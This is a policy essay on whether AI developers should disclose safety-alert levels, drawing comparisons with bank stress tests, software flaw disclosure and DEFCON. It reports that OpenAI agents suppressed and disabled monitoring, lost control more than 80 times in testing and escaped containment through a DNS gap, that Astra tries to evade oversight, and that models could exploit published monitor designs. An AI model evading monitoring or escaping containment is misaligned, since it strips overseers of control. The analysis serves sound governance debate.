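A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (2014), Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra concluded that publishing the results is beneficial overall because it makes the financial system more stable, but identified four possible drawbacks. Banks may find it harder to share risks with each other. Managers may make worse decisions in order to look good. Investors may overreact, partly because each of them is guessing how the others will respond. Traders may also do less research of their own, which would make market prices less informative for regulators.

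A simple example illustrates the cost to risk-sharing. Suppose investors will fund a bank only if they expect its assets to be worth at least 100. In a good year, eight of ten banks have assets worth 110 and two have assets worth 70. (These numbers are invented.) Investors who cannot tell them apart expect an average of

(8 × 110 + 2 × 70) / 10 = 102,

so they fund all ten. If the regulator published the results, the two weak banks would lose their funding. In a bad year, six banks have assets worth 110 and four have assets worth 70. The average is now 94, so investors who know nothing more refuse to fund any of them, and publishing the results saves the six strong ones.

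Goldstein and Yaron Leitner modeled this formally in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018). Secrecy can help while most banks are sound and people believe they are, but it hurts the sound banks once people suspect all of them. Even in the good year, secrecy leads investors to fund two weak banks unknowingly.

The effect of publishing a bad result also depends on what happens next. In 2009 American regulators published stress test results for 19 large banks and announced that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. No run followed, probably in part because the Treasury had promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise. In 2010 European regulators published results showing that the main Irish banks had passed. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The rescue made later European tests harder to believe.

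### Three deadlines for telling the public

How well delayed disclosure works depends on what starts the clock and who can stop it.

Since 2010, US law has required the Federal Reserve to name discount-window borrowers 24 to 27 months after each loan, at the end of the eighth quarter after the one in which the bank borrowed. The Federal Reserve's chair can publish the names sooner but cannot extend the delay.

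The evidence on delayed disclosure is mixed. In March 2011, after losing a court case, the Federal Reserve released the names of banks that had borrowed from its discount window during the financial crisis. Anya Kleymenova found in *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures* that the banks' cost of capital fell afterwards, so investors did not punish them for old loans. But the banks also began to hold more liquid assets, apparently to avoid needing the window again. Delayed disclosure does not stop desperate banks from borrowing. In the week that SVB failed, discount-window lending reached a record of about $153 billion, even though borrowers knew their names would be published in 2025.

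Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, gives the software's maker 90 days after reporting a flaw to fix it before the team publishes the details. If the maker fixes it in time, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Project Zero may grant 14 more days if a maker is nearly ready and asks for them. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has only seven days to fix it.

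Project Zero has shown that it will publish when its deadline expires. In January 2015 it released details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to fix it, and Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk. The team introduced the 14-day extension the following month. In 2025 it began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. These announcements let the public know that a problem exists without showing attackers how to exploit it.

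Project Zero's deadline seems to work. The team reported that software makers took an average of 52 days to fix flaws in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018, and that they had fixed 93% of the flaws it reported between 2019 and 2021. These are the team's own figures, and makers may take a famous team at Google more seriously than an unknown researcher. But *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) studied a much wider group and found that publishing a flaw made the software's maker about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

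The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies listed on the stock market, adopted a much shorter deadline in 2023. A listed company must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The four days run from that decision rather than from the break-in or its discovery. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but the rule sets no fixed time limit for the decision.

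Only the US attorney general can grant a delay, and only after finding that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The delay is normally up to 30 days and can be extended by up to 30 more, then by up to another 60 in extraordinary national security cases. AT&T discovered in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and the company told the public in July, 84 days after learning of the theft.

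There is less evidence that the SEC's deadline works. In the first months, many companies reported incidents before deciding whether they were material. In May 2024, an SEC official asked companies to put such reports in a different section of the form, so that investors would notice the material ones. The early reports suggest that companies feared reporting too late, but do not show that investors or customers were safer. A ransomware gang also tried to use the rule against one of its victims in November 2023, before the rule took effect, by complaining to the SEC that the victim had not reported the attack.

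| | Discount-window loans | Project Zero | SEC cyber rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The loan | Reporting the flaw to its maker | The company's decision that the incident is material |
| Normal wait | 24 to 27 months | 90 days, often plus 30 after a fix | Four business days |
| Who can extend it | Nobody | Project Zero | The attorney general |
| Evidence that it works | Mixed: investors stayed calm, but banks still avoid the window | Fairly good: faster fixes | Weak: prompt reports, unclear benefit |

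### When secrecy has been defensible

Secrecy is easiest to defend when publicity would do the damage, as with a bank run or an unfixed software flaw. Even then, the people who know the secret must be able to act on it. SVB's supervisors had the information but were unsure who could make decisions and how much proof they needed. The Federal Reserve has since started sending senior officials a monthly report of unresolved concerns, which makes it harder for problems to be ignored. Project Zero has no legal power over software makers, but its disclosure deadline gives them a reason to fix flaws quickly.

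Officials also have to keep the secret safe, and a regulator that collects every company's weaknesses in one place becomes an attractive target for hackers. In July 2026 US bank regulators announced that they would limit how they send and store the most sensitive examination material, sometimes reading it at the bank instead, and would tell banks within 72 hours about any compromise of their data (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*).

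A fixed end date keeps temporary secrecy from becoming permanent. It works best when an outside event starts the countdown and the party with something to hide cannot extend it. The discount-window rule meets both conditions. The SEC's rule meets only the second, because the countdown doesn't start until the company calls an incident material, and the company can be slow to do so. CAMELS ratings have no end date.

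The public also needs a later account detailed enough to show whether officials acted well on what they knew. Within two months of SVB's failure, the Federal Reserve published its review along with the bank's confidential examination reports and ratings letters, which is how outsiders know that supervisors were slow. But the Fed released those files because the bank had failed. If supervisors were just as slow with another bank, and interest rates happened to fall in time to save it, the public wouldn't know.

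## Which reasons for military secrecy apply to an AI developer?

Bank regulators have an unusually good argument for secrecy, because news that a bank is weak can make it weaker. An AI developer that wants to keep its safety-alert level private needs a similar argument that disclosure itself would cause harm. The US military's reasons for not announcing the DEFCON level might include one. American leaders probably keep it secret to hide their plans and suspicions from an opponent, to avoid provoking the opponent into raising its own alert level, and to keep domestic politics out of decisions about the level.

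Each reason for military secrecy has a counterpart at an AI company, though the company's opponents are thieves and competitors rather than armies. Companies also worry about lawsuits and sales, which matter little to a military commander. OpenAI has already lost the benefit of constant silence, because it told the public in August that Astra might be "Critical". Reporters would now reasonably draw conclusions from a "no comment" about its next model.

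### Thieves, hostile states and the models themselves

An enemy who learns the DEFCON level can predict some of what American forces will do next. Disclosing an AI developer's alert level could also help someone steal its model, and a thief who copies the weights has the whole model. If a company published a "Critical" rating for cyberattacks, a foreign intelligence service would know which company to break into, and if the company also announced that it had stopped work to repair its security, the service would know when to do it. A DEFCON level is out of date as soon as it changes, while a model is worth stealing until other developers catch up.

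Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release, gives this argument some support. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private online chat gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it in April. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location, partly from details of Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. They had apparently not used the model for cyberattacks.

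The announcement is hard to blame for the intrusion, though. Anthropic was giving about 40 companies access to the model, and David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people could probably reach it and that a leak was "bound to happen". The intruders relied on a contractor's access and a guess about the model's location, and disclosing an alert level would not have given them either. Withholding the announcement would not have hidden the model's existence, because Anthropic had already left details of it in a publicly accessible database, where Fortune found them.

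Hostile states can also assume that every leading developer has an unreleased model better than its last one. They would benefit more from knowing where the weights are, who can access them and which protections are missing, and a company can publish its alert level without revealing any of that. In its August notice about Astra, OpenAI named broad measures such as isolated testing environments and stronger encryption, but did not explain how they worked. It also admitted that some work on Astra fell short of its new security requirements. Because it was pausing that work, the admission was less useful to a thief. A company that couldn't pause so quickly would have a good reason to wait a few days before announcing anything.

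The models under test can also be opponents, a problem DEFCON does not have because the forces on alert are not trying to escape their commanders' control. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A model that can do this might benefit from a detailed public account of the company's monitors if it found one on the web or in its training data. That is a serious reason to withhold the monitors' design but a weak reason to withhold the alert level, which would reveal only that people were worried.

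### Rivals who might speed up

A rise in DEFCON threatens the other side, which may respond with an alert of its own. Competitors learn from an AI developer's alert that a more capable model is possible and that the company that built it may be about to slow down. Either piece of information could lead a competitor to hurry. The results may also be harder to undo than those of a military alert. The Americans and the Soviets could stand down their forces after the Cuban crisis, but a company that rushes out a model can't take back what its rivals have learned from it.

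The summer of 2026 provides one weak test of this. According to Axios, Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's August pause, arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Anthropic did not announce that it was speeding up either, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it had done so quietly.

Altman limited what competitors could gain from the news. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, he said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The leading companies had signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. Companies that meant what they signed have a reason to announce their alerts, because a competitor that hears why OpenAI stopped can check its own test environments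 for the same fault.

Information about methods is the most likely to help a rival go faster. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave this as one reason for redacting METR's review. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in December 2025 to block a California law that requires developers to reveal what data they train on. xAI made a related argument, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and saying that training data are "valuable precisely because they are not public". That may well be true of datasets and training methods, but a company can announce a pause without revealing either.

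### Alarm and share prices

Fear of panic is a doubtful explanation for DEFCON's secrecy, but investors do react quickly to alarming news about AI. After details of Anthropic's Mythos model leaked in March 2026, shares in American cybersecurity companies fell. By mid-afternoon in London on 27 March, CrowdStrike was down 5.4% and Tenable 8.3% (ShareCompare, 2026). Cybersecurity shares fell again in April after Anthropic officially described what the model could do, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

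These falls are poor evidence for keeping an alert level secret, partly because falling share prices don't make a model more dangerous. In April, at least, investors were worried about AI disrupting software and security businesses, which is a matter of competition rather than safety. The March fall may have been an overreaction, since the bank Berenberg told clients that the abilities under discussion were "not new in principle". But it followed a leak, when investors had no official account.

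Keeping the level secret also creates inside information, because people who know the level can trade against people who don't. Someone who learned of the March news in advance and bet against $1 million of Tenable shares would have been about $83,000 ahead by that afternoon. Once OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, an employee who knows that a large training run has stopped will know something that buyers of those shares would want to know.

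Keeping the DEFCON level secret creates little risk of insider trading. An officer could in theory buy shares in a weapons maker during a secret alert, but the military has no shares of its own to trade. If an AI developer told regulators and outside assessors its alert level in confidence, more people could misuse that information.

### An alert as evidence in court

California's lawsuit against OpenAI has given AI companies a new reason for secrecy. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed it on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices,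 and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

Bonta uses OpenAI's own statements to argue that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable". The complaint points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Bonta also cites the October report on agents that disabled monitoring, and a later OpenAI research report that found more capable models harder to supervise, according to Boone. A company lawyer could conclude that any published warning may later be used to prove the company knew of the danger. A dated record of alert levels would be even more useful to a plaintiff. Generals deciding whether to raise the DEFCON level have little reason to worry about creating evidence for a lawsuit.

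But Bonta criticizes OpenAI's silence at least as strongly as its warnings. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday's office also announced that it was joining 15 states in demanding more openness about the break-in, in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

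The two counts are rare evidence of how many incidents the public doesn't hear about. If both cover the same kind of incident, the public knew about no more than a third of those incidents. The counts may not be fully comparable, and OpenAI may still have been investigating some cases or waiting for other companies to fix their systems.

A secret alert level could still end up in court. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and a subpoena can cover internal records as well as published ones. The central accusation of deception is that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own policies. That accusation would be harder to make against a company that had published an accurate alert level.

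OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a longer statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said that since July it had published its own technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and created a disclosure framework.

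Bonta's claims are allegations, and a court may reject them. The lesson for other companies would depend on why OpenAI won or lost. If it lost because its warnings showed that it knew the risks, those companies would probably publish fewer warnings. If it lost because its reassurances were false, they would be more careful about reassuring people.

The standard penalty is small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. But a court might count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works.

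### Would managers still raise the alert?

Publicizing an alert could create several problems for the developer, including legal risk. If together they are bad enough, managers may avoid raising the alert at all. This argument from candour is the most serious one for keeping the level secret because, if it is right, publicity would make the public less safe.

Suppose harm would cause a loss of 100, and an alert brings precautions that cost 2 and reliably prevent it. (These numbers are invented.) With a secret level, a manager raises the alert when

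chance of harm × 100 > 2,

that is, when the chance is above 2%. Now suppose the level is public, and publicity costs the company another 8 in bad headlines, lost customers and legal trouble. The total cost is 10, so the manager waits until the chance of harm is above 10%. Every case in between goes unflagged.

Suppose three such cases have chances of 3%, 6% and 9%. If the level is secret, the manager flags all three, spends 6 on precautions and prevents an expected loss of 3 + 6 + 9 = 18. If the level is public, the manager flags none, and the world is worse off by 18 − 6 = 12.

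If the 8 is damage that a public alert would help thieves do, and the only alternative is no alert, the manager's decision to wait for a 10% chance is right for everyone. If the 8 is only embarrassment and lost sales, waiting protects the company at everyone else's expense.

DEFCON decisions are less exposed to this pressure. A commander who raises readiness tires crews, cancels training and perhaps causes a political row, but doesn't lose customers. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee candour. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to downgrade it even though its ratings were secret.

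Triggers set in advance leave a manager less freedom to make this calculation. If a test score or a detector sets off the alert, the manager can't skip it to avoid bad publicity. OpenAI's monitoring of training runs works roughly like this. Staff only have to decide whether an alarm is false, which is a much narrower question than whether an alert would be worth the trouble.

Managers would still choose the tests and thresholds and decide which alarms were false. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into a real warning and advised that the hacking test did not need to stop. Outside checkers therefore need to see the alerts a company dismissed as well as the ones it acted on. The Next Web reported that after the break-in, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help review the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved.

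These reviews came after the damage, but the prospect of a review can influence a manager beforehand. Suppose outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering that a manager kept quiet, and the company would lose 16 if they found out. Silence then brings an average loss of 8, which cancels the 8 that publicity adds, and the threshold returns to 2%.

### When the warning is an advertisement

Publicity did not deter OpenAI from announcing its doubts about Astra, but a warning about a powerful model can also be good for business. In April 2026, Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Four weeks after its own warning about Astra, OpenAI launched the model, claiming that it had overtaken Anthropic and matched humans on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*). OpenAI also admitted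 at the launch that Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight, which is less clearly good for business.

In the earlier example, if a warning were worth 1 to the company as advertising, the cost of an alert would fall from 2 to 1. The manager would then raise the alert whenever the chance of harm was above 1%. The same manager could be too quick to announce that a model was dangerously capable and too slow to announce that the company had lost control of one. OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 roughly fit this pattern, although mistakes also take longer to investigate, which may explain some of the delay.

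Outsiders can sometimes check whether a company has exaggerated. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws. That is better evidence of the model's abilities than Anthropic's own announcement, because Mozilla was not selling the model. Even so, Lindner was unsure how much of the supposed danger was hype.

In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026), the technology journalist Casey Newton called AI companies "lousy messengers on AI safety" but thought it would be foolish to ignore them. He seems right. The objection that warnings are marketing is a good reason to demand evidence with them and to make companies publish unflattering alerts on the same terms as flattering ones, but a poor reason for a company to keep its warnings to itself. DEFCON mostly avoids this suspicion because its level isn't announced.

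### Reasons for openness that are weaker for DEFCON

The military mostly uses DEFCON to respond to dangers from other people. An AI developer's safety-alert level is a judgement about its own models, security and staff, and the company profits if the judgement is favourable. OpenAI has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure and does not expect a profit until at least 2030, according to The Next Web, so a long pause would be expensive. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of the companies' safety efforts would depend partly on market pressures. If the level is secret, outsiders can't judge how much those pressures have affected it.

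An AI company is also not accountable to voters. Voters can remove a president, and senators questioned Thomas Gates within weeks of the 1960 alert. Customers can leave an AI company, but the organisations whose systems OpenAI's agents entered had not agreed to take part in its tests. Bonta argues that people who depend on computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

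Legislators can act on the public's behalf only if they know what is happening. In August, Representative Ted Lieu of California called on Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. According to a news report carried by his office, he wanted it passed within the year because advanced models were already hacking other companies. The bill is about control rather than disclosure, but the argument for it depended on incidents that had become public.

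A security team that hears about a model's hacking abilities can patch its systems and watch for intruders, whereas a family warned of an incoming missile can do little. OpenAI gave a similar reason in August for developing such models, saying they should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

Besides warning about Mythos, Anthropic gave early access to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft so they could look for flaws in their own systems and in important open-source software. It also offered them $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security work, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

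In this case, access to the model mattered more than the warning, because Mozilla needed the model to find the 271 flaws. An alert level alone might still persuade a security team to install patches it had delayed, or to restrict what AI agents could do on its network. A developer could disclose the level only to defenders, though the unauthorised use of Mythos suggests that such arrangements are hard to keep secure.

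### What the secrecy protects

| What secrecy protects | Examples | What publishing only the level would do |
|---|---|---|
| The details | Where the weights are, unrepaired security flaws, how monitors work, training methods and data | Reveal very little of this |
| The level itself | Not attracting thieves before protections are ready, not prompting rivals to hurry, candour among managers | Create a real but uncertain risk |
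| Only the company | Avoiding lawsuits, embarrassment, lost sales and a lower share price | Cost the company money, often for reasons the public would want to know |

The best reasons for secrecy are reasons to withhold details. Anthropic's case for its redactions and xAI's case for withholding its training data are both of this kind, whatever their merits. Such reasons justify leaving details out of an announcement, but not staying silent about a pause. Evaluators such as METR have mostly pressed for these details, or at least for the right to say what is missing, because nobody could check the company's reasoning from the alert level alone.

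The reasons for keeping the alert level itself secret are weaker for an AI developer than for DEFCON. The risk of theft supports a short delay in disclosing it while the company secures a model. The evidence that rivals would speed up is weak, because it comes from one summer in which the most closely watched rival did not visibly change course.

It is harder to say whether the need for candour justifies secrecy at an AI developer. The public has no duty to protect OpenAI from embarrassment or from a lawsuit it deserves to lose, but if managers raise fewer alerts to avoid either one, people outside the company bear the extra risk.

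## Should the level be published, delayed or given only to regulators?

A developer willing to disclose its safety-alert level still has to decide what to disclose, who receives it and by when. A promise to publish "promptly" is too vague, because a company could claim to have kept it after the one-day wait for the Astra rating and, less plausibly, after the roughly three-week wait for the July pause.

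The four rules below are precise enough to enforce. In each, the level is a short status report covering the developer's hazard ratings, operating status and any serious ongoing incidents. No law or company uses any of these rules in full. The deadlines are only examples, though SB 53 uses periods of 24 hours and 30 days for other purposes.

| | Immediate publication | Delayed disclosure | Regulator-only disclosure | Split disclosure |
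|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer discloses | Current level and precautions | Each change of level, with dates and reasons | Current level, reasons and evidence | Operating status, technical reasons and a full file |
| To whom | Everyone | Everyone | One public authority | Status and reasons to everyone, file to a regulator |
| How soon | Within 24 hours of a change | 30 days after a change | Within 24 hours | Status and file within 24 hours, reasons within 30 days |
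| Who checks | Embedded assessors | Embedded assessors, using the company's records | The regulator's inspectors | The regulator, by comparing the status with the file |
| On breach | A fine for each day the level is wrong | A fine and loss of the right to delay | A fine, and the regulator may publish the level | A fine, and the regulator publishes the correct status |

Fines alone might not work, because SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of stopping a large training run. Three of the rules therefore add another penalty.

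### The best case for each

If a company must publish its level immediately, it can't choose when to disclose a change. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have kept its July pause quiet until it had new safeguards to announce. Employees could also check whether the company was being honest, because many of them know when a large training run has stopped and could see whether the public status matched. If a company reports in confidence, most of its staff never find out what it reported.

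Delayed disclosure gives a company time to find out what happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and restored limited access before telling the public. The public could do nothing about the problem while it was happening, but that may be acceptable for a fault confined to one internal model.

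A company that discloses its level only to regulators can tell them everything, including details that a thief would want. A regulator can also compare companies. If three developers restricted testing in the same week because their agents got around the same piece of software, the regulator could spot the pattern, while each company would see only its own incident. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, recommended a version of this when it urged OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

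Under split disclosure, the public learns quickly that work has stopped, a thief learns little about why, and a regulator has the evidence to check the public statement. Its weakness is that people will guess at the reason. In October 1973 Americans knew about the alert but not about Brezhnev's letter, and many suspected Watergate was the reason. Publishing a broad category with the status, such as "security" or "model behaviour", would leave less room for rumours.

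### What researchers and companies have proposed

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on how companies use unreleased models, described a significant lack of public information and a possible legal loophole. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argued that most disclosure duties begin when a company releases a model, so regulators get few signals about models that companies keep internal.

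The most detailed proposal for filling this gap resembles split disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data. It proposes that developers publish a general report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of these models changes significantly. They would give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

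Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four questions. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond? How do the abilities of its internal and public models differ? What safeguards does it use? What share of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The answers would help outsiders judge whether a company is well prepared, but not whether anything is wrong today. If a company reported only its current state every 90 days, the chance of a report falling during September's eleven-day pause would have been about 12% (11 ÷ 90). The pause might have triggered an early report if it counted as a "significant change", but Charnock and colleagues leave that term for others to define. One definition they discuss, from Delaney and others (2026), would require a company to update its report whenever a change undermined its published safety case.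 The September escape would probably have qualified if OpenAI had published a safety case for that training run, because the company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

Charnock and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. They would share figures on how much computing power goes to internal research only with regulators or evaluators under confidentiality agreements, because a company that revealed a shift toward such research might prompt rivals to do the same. That is sensible, but the public would miss some of the best evidence that AI research was speeding up. Charnock and colleagues would also keep details of safeguards confidential, since attackers or misaligned models could exploit them. They also worry that a company might point to a rival's weaker practices to excuse its own.

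Their answer on honesty is less convincing. They concede that outsiders may struggle to verify a report, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a false report could be used against them later. But a company can leave out a great deal without writing anything false. When OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control, it had publicly disclosed 27.

OpenAI's policy statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), called for prompt written notice to organisations whose systems a model has broken into during development or testing. These organisations have the most urgent use for the news, and any of the four rules could add them as recipients. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but the company was still working out which ones.

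### Comparing the rules

What people can do with a disclosure depends on its content as well as its speed. Security teams can use a hazard rating for hacking, and other developers can use the technical cause of a pause. Under split disclosure, outsiders would first learn the company's operating status. They can do the least with this information, which mainly helps them hold the company to account.

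Immediate publication helps attackers most, because they learn which model is worth stealing and perhaps when the company is repairing its defences. Delayed disclosure keeps this information from them at the time, as does disclosure only to regulators, provided the regulators can protect their files.

Managers have the strongest reason to avoid raising an alert if it will make headlines the next day. This is a problem for both immediate publication and split disclosure. A delay reduces the harm from headlines but not from a later lawsuit. Reporting only to a regulator avoids the publicity, but the regulator's reaction may be worse. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, citing national security.

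A company's claim is easiest to verify when someone outside the company can see the evidence for it. Charnock and colleagues describe how METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access to their most capable internal models for its first comparison of risks across companies. A regulator with legal powers could do similar work without being invited.

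Delaying disclosure also gives a company time to alter its records. The company could rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of its status report every day. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and it changes if anyone edits the document. When the report came out 30 days later, anyone could check that it matched the hash. A match would prove that the company hadn't changed the report since publishing the hash, but not that the report was accurate.

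The coverage of Astra showed how easily a rating such as "Critical" can be misread. A statement such as "we have stopped training our most capable models" is hard to misread. A regulator can ask what a rating means, but the public has to rely on explanations from the company and reporters.

### Three cases

In August 2026 the useful warning was that Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking. OpenAI published it within a day, as immediate publication would have required. Under an instruction attached to the possible rating, OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and tests. Under delayed disclosure, the public would have heard on 5 September, around the time the model launched, leaving security teams almost no time to prepare. Split disclosure would have done little better, because the partial pause would have been public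 at once but the rating could have waited. A sensible version of split disclosure would treat a hazard rating as urgent whenever outsiders could use it to protect themselves.

Immediate publication would have made news of the September pause public on 21 September instead of 25 September. The model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Other developers could use this information to check for a similar gap, but under split disclosure OpenAI could have waited until 20 October to publish the cause. The regulator, which would have had the file from the start, would have needed permission to warn other developers sooner.

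The third case is hypothetical. A thief is slowly copying a model's weights, at 1% an hour to avoid notice. The company spots the theft when 10% is gone and needs 48 hours to find and close every route. (These numbers are invented.) If the thief suspects nothing, they have 58% of the weights when the company shuts them out, and an incomplete copy is much less useful than a whole one. Now suppose the company has to announce the theft after 24 hours, when the thief has 34%. The thief stops hiding and copies 10% an hour, which takes another

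(100 − 34) / 10 = 6.6 hours.

The thief then has the whole model more than 17 hours before the company can close the last route. Disconnecting everything immediately might be a better response, but it could also prevent the company from identifying the thief.

| Case | Immediate publication | Delayed disclosure | Regulator-only disclosure | Split disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra rating, August 2026 | Security teams hear by 7 August, as they did | They hear around the launch, too late to prepare | They depend on the regulator to warn them | Public sees the partial pause by 7 August, but perhaps not the rating until September |
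| Training pause, September 2026 | Public hears by 21 September, four days sooner than it did | Public hears on 20 October, 19 days after work resumed | Regulator can question OpenAI during the pause; public may never hear | Public hears of the pause by 21 September and the cause by 20 October |
| Theft in progress (hypothetical) | Thief may learn of discovery and finish copying | Thief gets no warning for 30 days, but neither do people at risk from the stolen model | Authorities can help without alerting the thief | Thief gets a warning if the public status changes |

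Immediate publication and split disclosure would both work in the theft case if they included a short exception for attacks still under way. The exception would have to end once the company had shut the thief out or the thief had the whole model. After that, secrecy mostly keeps the news from people who may need to defend themselves against the stolen model.

### Who defines the steps?

If companies write their own steps, outsiders may be unable to tell when a company has skipped one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks used phrases such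 as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. These scores measure written promises rather than behaviour, and several companies have since revised their frameworks.

A regulator could define a company's operating status more easily than it could define danger. "Restricted" might mean that the company had idled more than 10% of the computing power planned for frontier training for over 24 hours because of safety concerns, and "halted" that it had idled more than 90%. Inspectors could check this against the company's computing records. A list of reportable events will leave some events out. The Next Web pointed out that the German wiki full of agents' posts did not fit neatly into the EU code's categories of security breaches and serious harm. A status based on the company's response could cover unforeseen events, but only those the company responded to.

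A measure of computing power would also miss some decisions. On 28 September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of the model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A developer can postpone a release without idling any computers, so the status report would need a separate entry for models held back on safety grounds.

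### Common scales and shared triggers

With a common scale, "halted" would mean the same thing at every company. A shared trigger would also make every company halt on the same evidence. Suppose one developer restricts work at a 10% chance of serious trouble, and another waits for 40%. If identical test results suggest a 20% chance, the cautious company reports "restricted" and the other reports "normal". Readers could easily conclude that the less cautious company was safer.

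OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for something close to shared triggers in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to evolve into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until shared bars exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Three days later, Lehane endorsed shared bars, including bars for when development should slow or stop.

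Neither of them wrote down where the bar should be. In July the Future of Life Institute had complained that AI companies' calls for a pause did not define what would trigger one, what would end it or who would decide. Pachocki suggested who might decide, but not what would trigger or end a pause. Siddiqui (2026), who thought agreement might be difficult, reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* later promised concrete proposals for pacing development "soon".

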